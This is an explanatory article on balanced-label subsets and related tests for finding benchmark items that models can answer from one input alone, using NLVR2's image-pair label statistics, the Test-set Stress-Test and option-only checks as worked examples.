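# Balanced-label subsets: testing whether models guess answers from repeated inputs

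## Benchmark items that can be answered from one part alone

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers, usually scored by the share a model gets right. A balanced-label subset is a selection of these questions in which any picture, sentence or other piece of material that is repeated across questions appears equally often with each correct answer. Researchers use it to test whether a model works out its answers from the whole question or partly guesses them from one piece of it.

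Such a test is needed when a benchmark's questions combine two parts, such as a photograph and a sentence about it. The score is meant to measure how well a model relates the two parts, but it does so only if neither part gives away the answer by itself.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence is true of a picture. A picture of a dog asleep on a sofa appears three times, with the sentences "The dog is lying down", "There is one animal in the room" and "The sofa is bigger than the dog", and the correct answer is "true" each time. A model that has learned from its training data to answer "true" to pictures of this sort would get all three right even if it ignored the sentences. Each question is sound on its own, so someone checking the benchmark one question at a time would pass all three. The pattern is visible only across the questions. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) make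 the same point about flawed datasets in general in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, where they argue that people reason about examples one at a time, while learning algorithms pick up patterns that recur across many.

### Items, inputs and label tendencies

An *item* is a benchmark question and its correct answer, which is called the item's *label*. Each part of the question is an *input*, so the items above have two inputs, a picture and a sentence. A *repeated input* is one that occurs in more than one item. The dog picture is a repeated input because it appears with three different sentences, each of which occurs in only one item.

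The *label tendency* of an input is the probability that it carries the label "true" across all the items it could occur in, of which a benchmark holds only a sample. If people writing sentences about the dog would produce true and false ones equally often, the picture's label tendency is one half, and its three "true" labels would occur by chance one time in eight. If nine writers in ten would produce a true sentence, the label tendency is 0.9 and a model can exploit it. *Latent bias* means label tendencies away from one half that nobody designed and that a model could exploit. Suhr and Artzi (2019) use the term for pictures in *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*.

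Researchers usually look for latent bias with a *single-input model*, which receives only one of the inputs. The steps Feng and colleagues list are to choose the input to keep, remove everything else from the training and test items, train a new model from scratch on the stripped training items, and test it on the stripped test items. They applied this to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A model that received only the second sentence reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for the same type of model with both sentences.

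A high score from one part alone is a warning about the benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about the models tested on it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes experiments on SNLI and a related dataset in which models given both sentences correctly answered many items that single-input models got wrong. The models given both were evidently using the sentence that the single-input models didn't see, even though they could often have answered without it.

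With current models, researchers can run this check without training anything, by removing one input and asking for an answer anyway. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark of questions about images, tests models once without the image and once without the question. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran the image-free version on 23,250 items from 18 widely used benchmarks, with five models answering each item eight times. Average accuracy without the image was 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge. They then discarded every item that the models answered too accurately without the image, with a cutoff of 80% for yes/no items and 50% for the rest. This removed 40.7% of the pool.

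A careful reader could spot why many of those items fail. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, call items of this kind shortcut items, and give the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk, where the wording and answer options favour "gray" even without the image. But neither the dog picture nor general knowledge hints that the sentence beside the picture will be true. The hint comes from how people produced the items, so finding it takes a different test.

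### Why equal totals do not prevent the problem

Designers of true/false benchmarks usually try to have about as many "true" labels as "false" ones. This prevents a model from scoring well by giving the same answer every time. But a model can still guess the answer from one part of an item if that part is repeated across items and usually appears with the same label.

The label tendency *t* of an input is the probability that an item containing it is labelled "true". A guesser who knows only *t* does best to answer "true" when *t* is above one half and "false" when it is below, and is right with probability max(*t*, 1 − *t*). The expected share of "true" labels in the whole benchmark is the average of *t* over all items. This average can be one half even when the individual values are not. For example, if half the items contain pictures with *t* = 0.8 and the other half contain pictures with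 *t* = 0.2, the average is one half, but the guesser still scores 80%. To prevent guessing from pictures alone, each picture must appear with equal numbers of "true" and "false" labels, and the same applies to sentences.

### How NLVR2 came about

Suhr and Artzi studied this problem in the benchmark NLVR2 (Natural Language Visual Reasoning for Real). *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes how the benchmark was built. Each item has two photographs, an English sentence, and a label for whether the sentence is true of the pair. For example, one sentence is about whether the left photograph has more birds than the right. The two photographs always go together, so it is simplest to treat the image pair as one input and the sentence as the other.

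The researchers used an image search engine to find photographs, with queries such as "two acorns" for 124 kinds of animal and object. They then used the engine's similar-images tool to gather photographs that resembled each other. Paid online workers removed poor images and duplicates and marked the dull ones. The best eight images in each group formed a set, for a total of 17,685 sets.

A program then split each set of eight at random into four image pairs and showed all four to a worker. The worker picked two pairs and wrote a sentence that was true of those two and false of the other two. Each sentence therefore produced four items, two for each label. Another worker, or occasionally the same one, then relabelled each item separately. The researchers dropped the 8.5% of items whose new label contradicted the writer's intention. Because of such losses, each sentence in the finished benchmark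 has an average of 3.6 image pairs instead of four.

The researchers reserved 20% of the remaining items for development and testing. They collected four more judgments for each of these items and removed any item where two or more of the four disagreed with the label. They also kept each set of eight photographs within a single part of the benchmark, so that no model trains on photographs from the development set.

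| Part of NLVR2 | Different sentences | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 23,671 | 86,373 |
| Development | 2,018 | 6,982 |
| Public test | 1,995 | 6,967 |
| Unreleased test | 1,996 | 6,970 |
| Total | 29,680 | 107,292 |

Good sets of photographs were laborious to make, so the researchers put each set through the writing task twice, with the same four image pairs, to get more sentences. Most image pairs therefore appear with two sentences. These repeats are easy to trace because, according to Hugging Face's *NLVR2 / README.md*, each item has an identifier that names the set, the image pair within the set (0 to 3) and the sentence (0 or 1). A small number of image pairs appear more often because the same two photographs ended up together in more than one set. Identifiers alone will miss those repeats, but comparing the image addresses, which are also in the data files, will catch them.

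### Both labels for sentences, a free choice for image pairs

The writing task forces every sentence to occur with both labels. No comparable rule applies to image pairs. Take a set with image pairs A, B, C and D, and suppose that both writers happen to pick A and B:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | true | true | false | false |
| Second sentence | true | true | false | false |

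Each row contains two of each label, as the task requires, so the whole benchmark has equal numbers of each label if every set looks like this. But each column contains only one label. A model that could tell from the photographs alone which image pairs writers tend to pick would answer all eight items correctly without the sentences. If the second writer had picked C and D, every column would contain both labels. Picking A and C would have given column B both labels but left column D with only "false".

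Some choices of image pairs make a writer's job easier. Suhr and Artzi suggest that a writer who needs one sentence to fit two of four image pairs will probably pick the two that look most alike. A second writer shown the same four would then be inclined to pick the same two. If writers picked at random, repeats like the one in the table would be accidents, and no model could learn anything from them.

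Suhr and colleagues knowingly gave up control by letting the writers choose, because a fixed assignment sometimes left a writer with two image pairs that no reasonable sentence could separate from the other two. The older benchmark NLVR, which also pairs sentences with images, did not have this problem because its images were computer-made arrangements of coloured shapes. With shapes, unlike photographs, its makers could generate a second image for each one in a "true" item, with exactly the same objects rearranged, and use it in a "false" item with the same sentence.

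### What the single-input scores leave open

Suhr and colleagues did test for bias in both inputs, with two single-input models. The text-only model converted the sentence into numbers with a recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, and a second network turned the result into "true" or "false". The image-only model did the same with features from ResNet-152, a network that other researchers had already trained to recognise objects. The final version of the paper, from 2019, gives these accuracies on the development items:

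| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "true" | 50.9% |
| Text-only model | 50.9% |
| Image-only model | 51.6% |
| People | 96.2% |

The figure for people is slightly inflated because it excludes items on which people disagreed. Across the development and test items, the average was 93.1% before those items were removed and 96.1% afterward.

These numbers are out of date as a measure of what models can do. In the 2019 paper, the best system given both inputs got 54.1% on the development items. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such benchmarks, reports that LXMERT, a model pretrained on images and text together, soon raised accuracy to about 76%. *Visual Tokens on Demand* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.5% on the public test items for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

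Single-input scores have barely changed since then. In *Jointly Modeling Inter- & Intra-Modality Dependencies for Multi-modal Learning*, Madaan, Makino and colleagues (2024) trained a much stronger model, FIBER, on both inputs together and on each alone. It scored 85.3% with both inputs, 53.0% with the sentence alone and 52.1% with the photographs alone. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) found that versions of LXMERT trained on one input stayed at chance on the development items, and inferred that everything a model can learn from NLVR2 comes from combining the two inputs.

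Madaan and colleagues attribute the chance-level scores to a construction that eliminates language and visual biases. This explanation fits how the sentences were produced, but it is less certain for the photographs, because the construction controls only the sentences. If the image pairs carry no latent bias, it is because the writers' choices happened not to introduce any.

The 2019 image-only model is poor evidence on that point. It scored 51.6% from photographs alone, but the best system with both inputs scored only 54.1%, so the image-only result may reflect the weakness of models at the time as much as anything about the photographs. The image-only model also scored 60.1% on its own training items, where always answering "true" gives 50.8%, so it had learned something in those photographs that correlated with the labels. It may have memorised the images, which would not help on a development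 set with different ones, or it may have learned a pattern in writers' preferences that was too weak for that model to apply to new photographs. The later results with FIBER and LXMERT make an easily learned pattern less likely, though they too depend on what those models learned in training.

Feng and colleagues warn against reading too much into failures of this kind. They say a low score from a single-input model means only that this model did not confirm a pattern in its input, which may still exist. The image-only scores on NLVR2 could therefore mean either that image pairs have label tendencies close to one half, so there is no bias to find, or that some pairs lean towards one label and these models missed it.

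## Measuring how strongly a repeated input predicts its label

Researchers can look for biased image pairs by counting labels, without training a model. If the writers for NLVR2 had picked image pairs at random, an image pair that occurs in two items would get the same label both times in about half of cases. Matches are more common if some image pairs lean towards "true" and others towards "false". Suhr and Artzi counted the labels and found that they matched in clearly more than half of cases, even though the image-only models had scored close to chance.

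### Counting matching labels

One can make the count by grouping items by the input of interest, leaving out inputs that occur only once, and sorting the rest by how often they occur. The count for each group is the number of inputs that have the same label every time. If a fair coin decided each label, an input that occurs *n* times would have the same label every time with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, because the labels could be all "true" or all "false". This is 50% for two occurrences, 25% for three and 12.5% for four.

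These are the counts for the NLVR2 training set:

| Times the image pair occurs | Image pairs | Same label every time, observed | Same label every time, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33,866 | 21,267 (62.8%) | 16,933 (50%) |
| 3 | 345 | 128 (37.1%) | 86.3 (25%) |
| 4 | 377 | 103 (27.3%) | 47.1 (12.5%) |
| 5 | 28 | 5 (17.9%) | 1.8 (6.3%) |
| 6 | 9 | 1 (11.1%) | 0.3 (3.1%) |

The text of Suhr and Artzi's paper gives the expected number for three occurrences as about 43, but the 86.3 in their table is correct. The 43 comes from dividing 345 by 8, which counts only one of the two ways to get three identical labels.

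Among the image pairs that occur twice, there are 4,334 more matches than expected. The standard deviation of the count is about 106, allowing for the fact that each writer had to make exactly two of the four image pairs in a set "true". It would be 92 if every image pair were an independent coin toss. The excess is about 41 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

Fair coins are a suitable comparison for NLVR2 because its labels are almost evenly divided. If a share *q* of a benchmark's labels are "true", two labels drawn at random match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². With 70% "true" labels, this is 58%, so a 58% match rate would not be evidence that particular inputs tend to appear with one label.

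### From the match rate to label tendencies

The formula and bounds below are new calculations based on counts from Suhr and Artzi, who do not convert the match rate into label tendencies.

An image pair with label tendency *t* gets "true" twice with probability *t*² and "false" twice with probability (1 − *t*)². Adding these gives

P(same label) = *t*² + (1 − *t*)² = 1/2 + 2(*t* − 1/2)².

To get the match rate for the whole benchmark, average this over all the repeated image pairs. If their average label tendency is one half, the average of (*t* − 1/2)² is the variance of *t*, so

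P(same label) = 1/2 + 2 Var(*t*).

Because of the square, a lean towards "false" raises the match rate as much as an equal lean towards "true", so the match rate can reveal leanings that cancel out in the benchmark's overall share of "true" labels. In the training set, a match rate of 62.8% implies a variance of 0.064, or a standard deviation of about 0.25. The standard deviation would be about the same if every image pair had a label tendency of either 0.75 or 0.25.

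The development set matters more for judging scores because models are tested on it. No image pair occurs in it more than twice. Of the 2,931 pairs that occur twice, 1,781 (60.8%) have the same label both times, which implies a variance of 0.054.

How accurate could a guesser be on these image pairs if it knew every label tendency but never read a sentence? For an image pair with label tendency *t*, it would be right with probability max(*t*, 1 − *t*), which is one half plus the distance of *t* from one half. The match rate determines the average *squared* distance, but the guesser's accuracy depends on the average distance, so the result is a range:

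- **At least 60.8%.** The guesser does worst if the bias is concentrated in a few image pairs. This would be the case if 21.5% of them always had the same label and the rest were fair coins. The guesser would get all of the former right and half of the latter, for a total of 60.8%. Its minimum always equals the match rate.
- **At most 73.2%.** The guesser does best if the bias is spread evenly, with every image pair at a label tendency of 0.732 or 0.268. For a given average of the squared distances, the average distance is largest when all the distances are equal.

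Sampling error could move either end of the range by about two percentage points, but the whole range would still be well above the 51.6% that the image-only model scored on the development set. Either that model missed most of the available signal, or the signal is not in the photographs.

### Whether the two labels are independent

The formula assumes that an image pair's two labels are independent once its label tendency is fixed. The same assumption fails for the sentences in NLVR2. Each sentence starts out with two "true" and two "false" items, so two of its items chosen at random have the same label only one time in three, and the formula would give a negative variance.

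For image pairs, the labels may match too often for a reason no model could exploit. If both writers picked the two image pairs that looked most alike, their choice depended on the rest of the set, but a model sees each image pair by itself. Suhr and Artzi conclude that the bias probably exists only in the context of the set and may not matter in the NLVR2 task. If so, even 60.8% overestimates what a model could get from the photographs alone.

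Image pairs that occur three or more times offer a partial check, because they come from more than one set. If the other image pairs in the set were the whole explanation, labels from the same set would match 62.8% of the time, and labels from different sets 50% of the time. An image pair with four labels, two from each of two sets, would then have four identical labels with probability 0.628 × 0.628 × 0.5, or 19.7%. We would therefore expect about 74 of 377 such image pairs to have four identical labels, but 103 do.

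The image pairs that occur three times provide similar evidence. When each pair's three labels are compared two at a time, 58.1% of the comparisons match. If the other image pairs in the set explained everything, and two of the three labels came from the same set, the figure would be about 54.3%. If the photographs themselves explained everything, it would be about 62.8%. The observed value is in between, so the tendency seems to come partly from the photographs and partly from the other image pairs in the set. This evidence is only suggestive, because few image pairs occur three times and sets that share two photographs may share others too.

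Comparing two labels at a time also avoids a misreading of the table. Among image pairs that occur twice, the number with identical labels is 1.26 times the expected number, and among those that occur four times it is 2.2 times. This rise doesn't show that image pairs that occur more often are more biased. The ratio would rise even if they all had the same label tendencies, because a long run of identical labels is much rarer for a fair coin than for a biased one.

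### The 83.53% ceiling

Suhr and Artzi also calculated the accuracy a model could reach on the development set if it learned the bias perfectly and ignored the sentences. Their hypothetical model answers every item with the majority label of its image pair. If an image pair has one label of each kind, the model answers "true" both times and gets one item right. If an image pair occurs only once, the model gets that item right, because the pair's only label is also its majority label. The model's accuracy is 83.53%, which they call a worst-case scenario.

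The arithmetic is simple. The only errors come from the 1,150 image pairs that occur with both labels, and each of these costs the model one item. Its accuracy on the 6,982 development items is therefore

(6,982 − 1,150) / 6,982 = 83.53%.

This seems to mean that a model could answer five items in six from the photographs alone. But a further calculation, which is not in Suhr and Artzi's paper, shows that most of the figure has nothing to do with bias. If every label came from a fair coin, half of the 2,931 repeated image pairs would be expected to have both labels. The hypothetical model would lose about 1,465.5 items and still score

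(6,982 − 1,465.5) / 6,982 = 79.0%.

So the bias accounts for only about 4.5 percentage points of the ceiling. The rest arises because the calculation uses the answers it is supposed to predict. It counts all 1,120 single-occurrence items as correct, along with both items in every image pair whose labels match, even though half of all pairs would match by chance.

A better calculation predicts each item's label from the *other* item with the same image pair. The prediction is correct exactly when the two labels match, so it scores 60.8% on the repeated image pairs, compared with an expected 50% if the labels were fair coin flips. A guesser who knew each image pair's label tendency would score at least 60.8%, because knowing the tendency is at least as useful as having seen one other label.

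Anyone who reports a majority-label ceiling should also calculate its fair-coin value for the same benchmark, because that value depends on how often inputs repeat. Counting only repeated inputs, the fair-coin value is 75% when each input occurs twice and about 62% when each occurs ten times.

### Inputs that resemble each other without repeating

Counting labels works only if exactly the same input repeats. In many benchmarks the inputs are only similar, but the answer to one question can still help with another. VSI-Bench, for example, uses templates to generate most of its questions about the sizes, distances and numbers of objects in videos of indoor scenes. *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilds this benchmark, reports that always answering "2" scores 62% on the counting questions. The answer is "2" for 53% of them, and close answers get partial credit.

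Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a general way to find such patterns, called the Test-set Stress-Test. It uses *k*-fold cross-validation, a standard method of testing a model on data it did not train on:

1. Split the test questions into *k* parts, called folds. Brown and colleagues use five.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the text of four folds, including the answer options and correct answers but no images or videos. They use Qwen2-7B, a small open model.
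3. Have the model answer the questions in the remaining fold.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the one left out.

Every question then has a bias score from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model assigned to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, it depends on how close the model's answer was to the correct one. A high score means that training on the text of the other questions helped the model answer this one, or that the model could already answer it without the image.

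To separate these two possibilities, Brown and colleagues compare the model's scores before and after fine-tuning. On VSI-Bench, fine-tuning raised the score without the videos by 17.9 points, to about 43. On CV-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of still images, it raised the score by 13.1 points, although the gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points when they repeated the procedure. On MMMU, which tests expert knowledge, the model learned little from the other questions. Yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, evidently using knowledge it already had. A test that only removed the images would make MMMU look badly flawed, but it would not show that one MMMU question helps to answer another.

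#### What to keep together when splitting the questions

The result of a Test-set Stress-Test depends on how the questions are split. If they are split at random, questions about the same scene end up in different folds, and the model can use what it learned about a scene from one question to answer another. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the test with all the questions about a scene in the same fold. The gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what the language model learned applied to scenes it had not encountered. They recommend reporting both versions.

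An image-only version of the test could resolve the uncertainty about NLVR2 with the same comparison. With random folds, a model could memorise an image pair's label in one item and repeat it in the other. With grouped folds, where all the items from a set of photographs are in the same fold, the model would have to recognise from unfamiliar photographs which ones writers tend to pick. A high score with random folds and a chance-level score with grouped folds would suggest that the labels repeat but that nothing visible in the photographs predicts them. The text-only version can't resolve this because, as Brown and colleagues note, it can't detect patterns that involve the missing image.

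They also built a faster version with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It uses features defined by the researchers instead of the text, such as how often an object is the correct answer in the training folds. If a feature of a question depends on that question's own answer, it leaks the answer to the model. This is an easy mistake to make, and the same one as in the 83.53% ceiling. As a simple check, the researchers suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and making sure that no feature in that fold changes.

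This version can show where a pattern comes from. On questions about object size, the random forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that uses the most frequent answers. It relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object in the training folds. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate their size with little help from the video. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, which makes their size much harder to guess.

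#### What happened when the researchers pruned VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues used their findings to make VSI-Bench-Debiased, a version with fewer questions that a model can answer from the text alone. They wrote separate filters for each type of question, which cut the benchmark from 5,130 questions to 2,362. They then scored models with and without the videos. The gap between the two scores roughly measures how much a model gains from watching the videos.

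| Model | Full: with / without video | Gap | Debiased: with / without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 / 46.9 | 19.2 | 58.3 / 32.3 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | 57.1 / 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 / 32.0 | 16.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 / 32.5 | 11.1 | 41.5 / 28.2 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.9 / 27.0 | 9.0 | 29.6 / 21.2 | 8.5 |

The gap widened most for Cambrian-S and the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video, the models that had scored highest without the videos. The researchers had fine-tuned LLaVA-Video on 10,000 questions made the same way as those in VSI-Bench, which gave it a good opportunity to learn the patterns. The gap did not widen for LLaVA-OneVision, whose lower score without the videos had less room to fall.

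To check whether a smaller benchmark alone would change the gap, the researchers also removed a random 54% of the questions and repeated this ten times. The average gap for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video stayed at 12.4, so the benchmark's smaller size does not explain the 16.7 in the table. However, the filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. When the researchers instead used bias scores to remove the same share of every question type, the gap was 14.1, compared with 12.2 for random removal at the same rates. Pruning by bias score therefore widened the gap even with the mix held steady, but by less than the table suggests.

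There is also no single correct list of questions to remove, because different models select different questions. Of the 1,132 questions selected by the language model, the random forest or both, only 68 (6%) were selected by both. The overlap was no larger, at 5%, when each selected 200 questions. Brown and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement may come from the ranking, since the random forest ranked questions by bias score and the language model by how much fine-tuning had raised that score. When the researchers replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, another small language model, about 60% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions stayed the same. By contrast, anyone who applies the same definition of a repeated input to NLVR2 will get the same match rate.

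*ReVSI* argues that VSI-Bench needs rebuilding, partly because many of its answers are wrong, which pruning for bias does not fix. The ReVSI team re-annotated the objects by hand and wrote new questions. To make "2" a less reliable guess, they added counting questions about objects that occur only once and about the combined total of two kinds of object. They also dropped size questions about objects such as toilets and beds, whose dimensions hardly vary.

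### Checks that need no training

For multiple-choice benchmarks, a simpler check is to show a model only the answer options. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models this way on six benchmarks, and most did clearly better than random guessing. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning with four options per question, InternLM-2.5-7B chose the correct option 74.9% of the time without the question and 89.2% of the time with it.

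Cao and colleagues attribute this mainly to contamination, meaning that the benchmark questions were in the models' training data. Changing the order of the options barely affected accuracy. But when the researchers kept each correct answer and replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions, Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. It should have stayed about the same if the correct answers had just looked plausible by themselves. The researchers also trained LLaMA-3-8B on questions from 15 subjects in CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark. Its accuracy from the options alone rose from 33.3% to 62.9% in those subjects, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% in 15 others.

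Models can succeed without the question for reasons other than contamination. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the options from three benchmarks and examined the reasoning that some of them wrote out. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. In the written reasoning, models often tried to infer the missing question. When they did this on ARC, the question they inferred matched the real one 83% of the time if their answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. Inferring a missing question takes knowledge of the subject, so Balepur and colleagues argue that a high score from the options alone does not always mean that the benchmark is flawed.

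Other successes came from flaws in the items. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. A Gemini model that saw only the options chose the correct answer, the car engine, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

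Pruning a benchmark with this kind of test requires the same caution as the 83.53% ceiling. Cao and colleagues showed each model the options in four different orders and flagged an item if the model chose the correct answer at least twice. With four options, a random guesser would do this 26% of the time. If a flag from any one of 17 models is enough to remove an item, as their description suggests, 17 independent random guessers would remove more than 99% of the items in a sound benchmark. Real models' guesses are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but some of the removals must be due to luck. Average accuracy on HellaSwag fell by 22.77 points after pruning, and without a comparison with chance it is hard to know how much of the drop reflects contamination.

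Showing a model only the answer options doesn't work for a benchmark like NLVR2, where the options are always "true" and "false". An alternative is to replace one input with the same kind of input from another item. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum* on 23 benchmarks of questions about images. They tested models with the correct image and a random question, with the correct question and a random image, and with both replaced. They preferred random images to blank ones because models can behave unpredictably on inputs so unlike their usual ones.

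Many of the benchmarks designed to prevent guessing from the text were vulnerable to guessing from the image. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, models given the right image and the wrong question scored 41 points above the random baseline. They still had the original answer options, so they could pick the one that best suited the image. On POPE, which asks whether a given object is in an image, the combined answer of three models was right 90% of the time with the image and the question, but only 50% of the time with the image alone, no better than chance. POPE asks questions with both "yes" and "no" answers about the same images, so the image alone does not help a model guess the label.

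## Extracting the inputs that occur with both labels

Counting labels shows that NLVR2's image pairs tend to occur with one label more than the other, but it doesn't show whether models exploit this. To test models where this tendency cannot help, Suhr and Artzi selected the image pairs that occur once with "true" and once with "false". For each image pair, a model that answers from the photographs alone gets one item right and the other wrong.

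### The procedure

The same selection works for any true/false benchmark in which an input repeats:

1. Choose the input to neutralise. In NLVR2 this is the image pair.
2. Give every input a key, so that identical inputs have the same key. For an image pair, the key can be the addresses of the left and right images, in that order.
3. Group the items by key.
4. Keep the groups that contain both labels.
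5. If a kept group has more items with one label than the other, draw a random sample of the more common label to make the numbers equal. The items that remain are the *balanced subset*.
6. Put the groups with two or more items but only one label into the *unbalanced subset*. Set aside the *single-occurrence items*, whose input appears only once.

In pseudocode:

```
groups = group items by key(chosen input)

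for each group:
    T = items labelled "true"
    F = items labelled "false"
    m = min(size of T, size of F)

    if the group has one item:  add it to single_occurrence
    else if m = 0:              add the group to unbalanced
    else:                       add m random items from T
                                and m random items from F to balanced
```

The procedure can only neutralise bias in an input that repeats, and the biased input does not always repeat. In SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier, workers saw a first sentence and wrote a new second sentence for each of three labels. The first sentences therefore repeat, but they already occur with every label. The bias is in the second sentences, few of which occur twice, so the procedure would extract little.

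Complete duplicates are also worth looking for before grouping. If the same picture and sentence appear twice with opposite labels, the group looks balanced even though one of the labels must be wrong.

### The result on the NLVR2 development set

The 6,982 development items divide as follows:

| | Image pairs | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced subset | 1,150 | 2,300 |
| Unbalanced subset | 1,781 | 3,562 |
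| Single-occurrence items | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Total | 4,051 | 6,982 |

No image pair occurs more than twice in this set, so step 5 removes nothing. The balanced subset contains a third of the items. Some image pairs occur only once because the label checks removed their other item. Others never had a second sentence, because Suhr and colleagues withdrew writing tasks that nobody had completed after three days.

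An image pair in the unbalanced subset does not necessarily have a biased label tendency, because many image pairs have matching labels by chance.

### Why one input alone scores exactly 50%

Suppose a rule uses only the image pair *x* to choose its answer *g*(*x*), either "true" or "false". The balanced subset contains *m* "true" items and *m* "false" items with this image pair. The rule gives all 2*m* items the same answer, so it gets *m* right. This holds for every image pair, so the rule's accuracy on the whole subset is exactly 50%.

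The score is the same however the rule was obtained. The hypothetical model that scored 83.53% on the full development set by answering with each image pair's majority label gets 1,150 of 2,300 items right on the balanced subset.

A model that samples its answers can answer differently each time it is given the same photographs. If it answers "true" with probability *p*, the expected number of correct answers for an image pair is *mp* + *m*(1 − *p*) = *m*. Its expected accuracy is therefore 50%, but a single run can score higher or lower. For a model that chooses "true" or "false" with equal probability on each of the 2,300 items, the standard deviation of its accuracy is about one percentage point.

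A model that always gives the same answer to the same item can only score above 50% by answering differently when the photographs are the same, so its answers must depend on the sentence. But they may depend only on the sentence, so if the labels can be predicted from the sentences alone, a high score doesn't show that the model combines the two inputs.

### Deciding which inputs are identical

The proof assumes that items with the same key have the same input. The two ways of getting this wrong have very different consequences.

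If two copies of a photograph get different keys, the procedure makes two small groups instead of one. It equalises the labels in each group separately, so the photograph still has equal numbers of both labels in the balanced subset, but the subset can lose items. For example, if one copy appears in a single "true" item and the other in a single "false" item, each looks like a photograph that occurs only once, so both items are dropped.

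If two different photographs get the same key, the 50% guarantee fails. One photograph may belong to the "true" item and the other to the "false" item, and a model that can tell them apart could get both right without reading the sentences. It is therefore safer to leave some copies of the same photograph unmatched than to match different photographs.

#### Copies of images

The strictest rule matches only images with identical pixels and misses copies that were resized or saved again. To find those, researchers often use a *perceptual hash*, a short code computed from an image's coarse appearance so that similar images get similar codes.

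*MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of captioned images, reports removing about 21.6 million duplicates with such codes. Copies that differed only in compression or resolution had codes that were identical or differed by a few bits. But the codes are sensitive to flips, crops and colour shifts, so they can miss copies altered in these ways. Some unrelated images with similar colours and layouts also had codes only one bit apart, and these false matches are the greater danger for a balanced subset.

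*Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of 3D medical image datasets, uses a strict cutoff so that the duplicates it finds are reliable and their number is a lower bound. It also warns that the code depends on how software loads, rotates and resizes an image. Anyone who computes keys this way should process every image with the same software and settings.

Some inputs look alike without being copies. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a scanned-document collection, counts two forms with the same template as near-duplicates even if people filled them in differently. This makes sense when checking whether test documents resemble training documents. But in a balanced subset, the two forms need different keys, because what people wrote on them can change the answer to a question.

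Near-duplicates matter more for the unbalanced subset. A photograph that seems to occur only with "true" may have a slightly different copy that occurs with "false". One solution is to leave out doubtful cases, as *AgroGround* (2026) does in a benchmark of agricultural images. It flags two images if their 64-bit codes differ by at most six bits, and then computes a finer similarity score. It keeps images that score 0.90 or below, treating the match as a false alarm, and excludes those between 0.90 and 0.97 as ambiguous.

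If a benchmark has too few exact repeats, its designers may merge near-duplicates. The 50% result then applies only to rules that give the same answer to every input in a merged group.

#### Reordered images and reworded sentences

For NLVR2, the key should preserve the order of the two photographs. In a sample of 200 sentences, Suhr and colleagues found that 26.5% required something to be true of the left or right photograph specifically, so swapping the photographs can change the correct answer. A model could also learn to answer "true" to one order and "false" to the other.

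Matching repeated sentences requires similar care. Ignoring capital letters and extra spaces is usually harmless, but merging paraphrases is riskier. "The cup is not empty" and "There is something in the cup" mean much the same thing, but a model that has learned to associate the word "not" with false sentences may answer them differently. Merging them would stop the balanced subset from controlling for that association.

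### Groups with unequal numbers of labels

When inputs occur more than twice, many groups contain both labels in unequal numbers. Suppose a picture has three "true" items and one "false" item. There are three ways to treat it:

- Subsampling keeps the "false" item and one "true" item chosen at random. This is simple, but it discards half of the group, and the score depends slightly on which items the draw selects.
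- Weighting keeps all four items but counts each "true" item as one third. Both labels then have a total weight of one, so a rule that looks only at the picture still scores exactly 50%.
- Dropping the group avoids both random draws and weights, but it loses all four items.

Weighting gives the same score as averaging over every possible random draw. If a model's successes on the four items are independent and equally likely, the weighted score is as precise as an unweighted score on three items, while subsampling leaves only two. But the one "false" item has as much influence as the three "true" items together, so an error in its label distorts the score more.

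The choice between subsampling unevenly labeled groups and dropping them can affect many items. In the NLVR2 training set, 345 image pairs occur three times, and 217 of them have one label twice and the other once. Subsampling would keep 434 of the 651 items in these groups, while dropping the groups would keep none.

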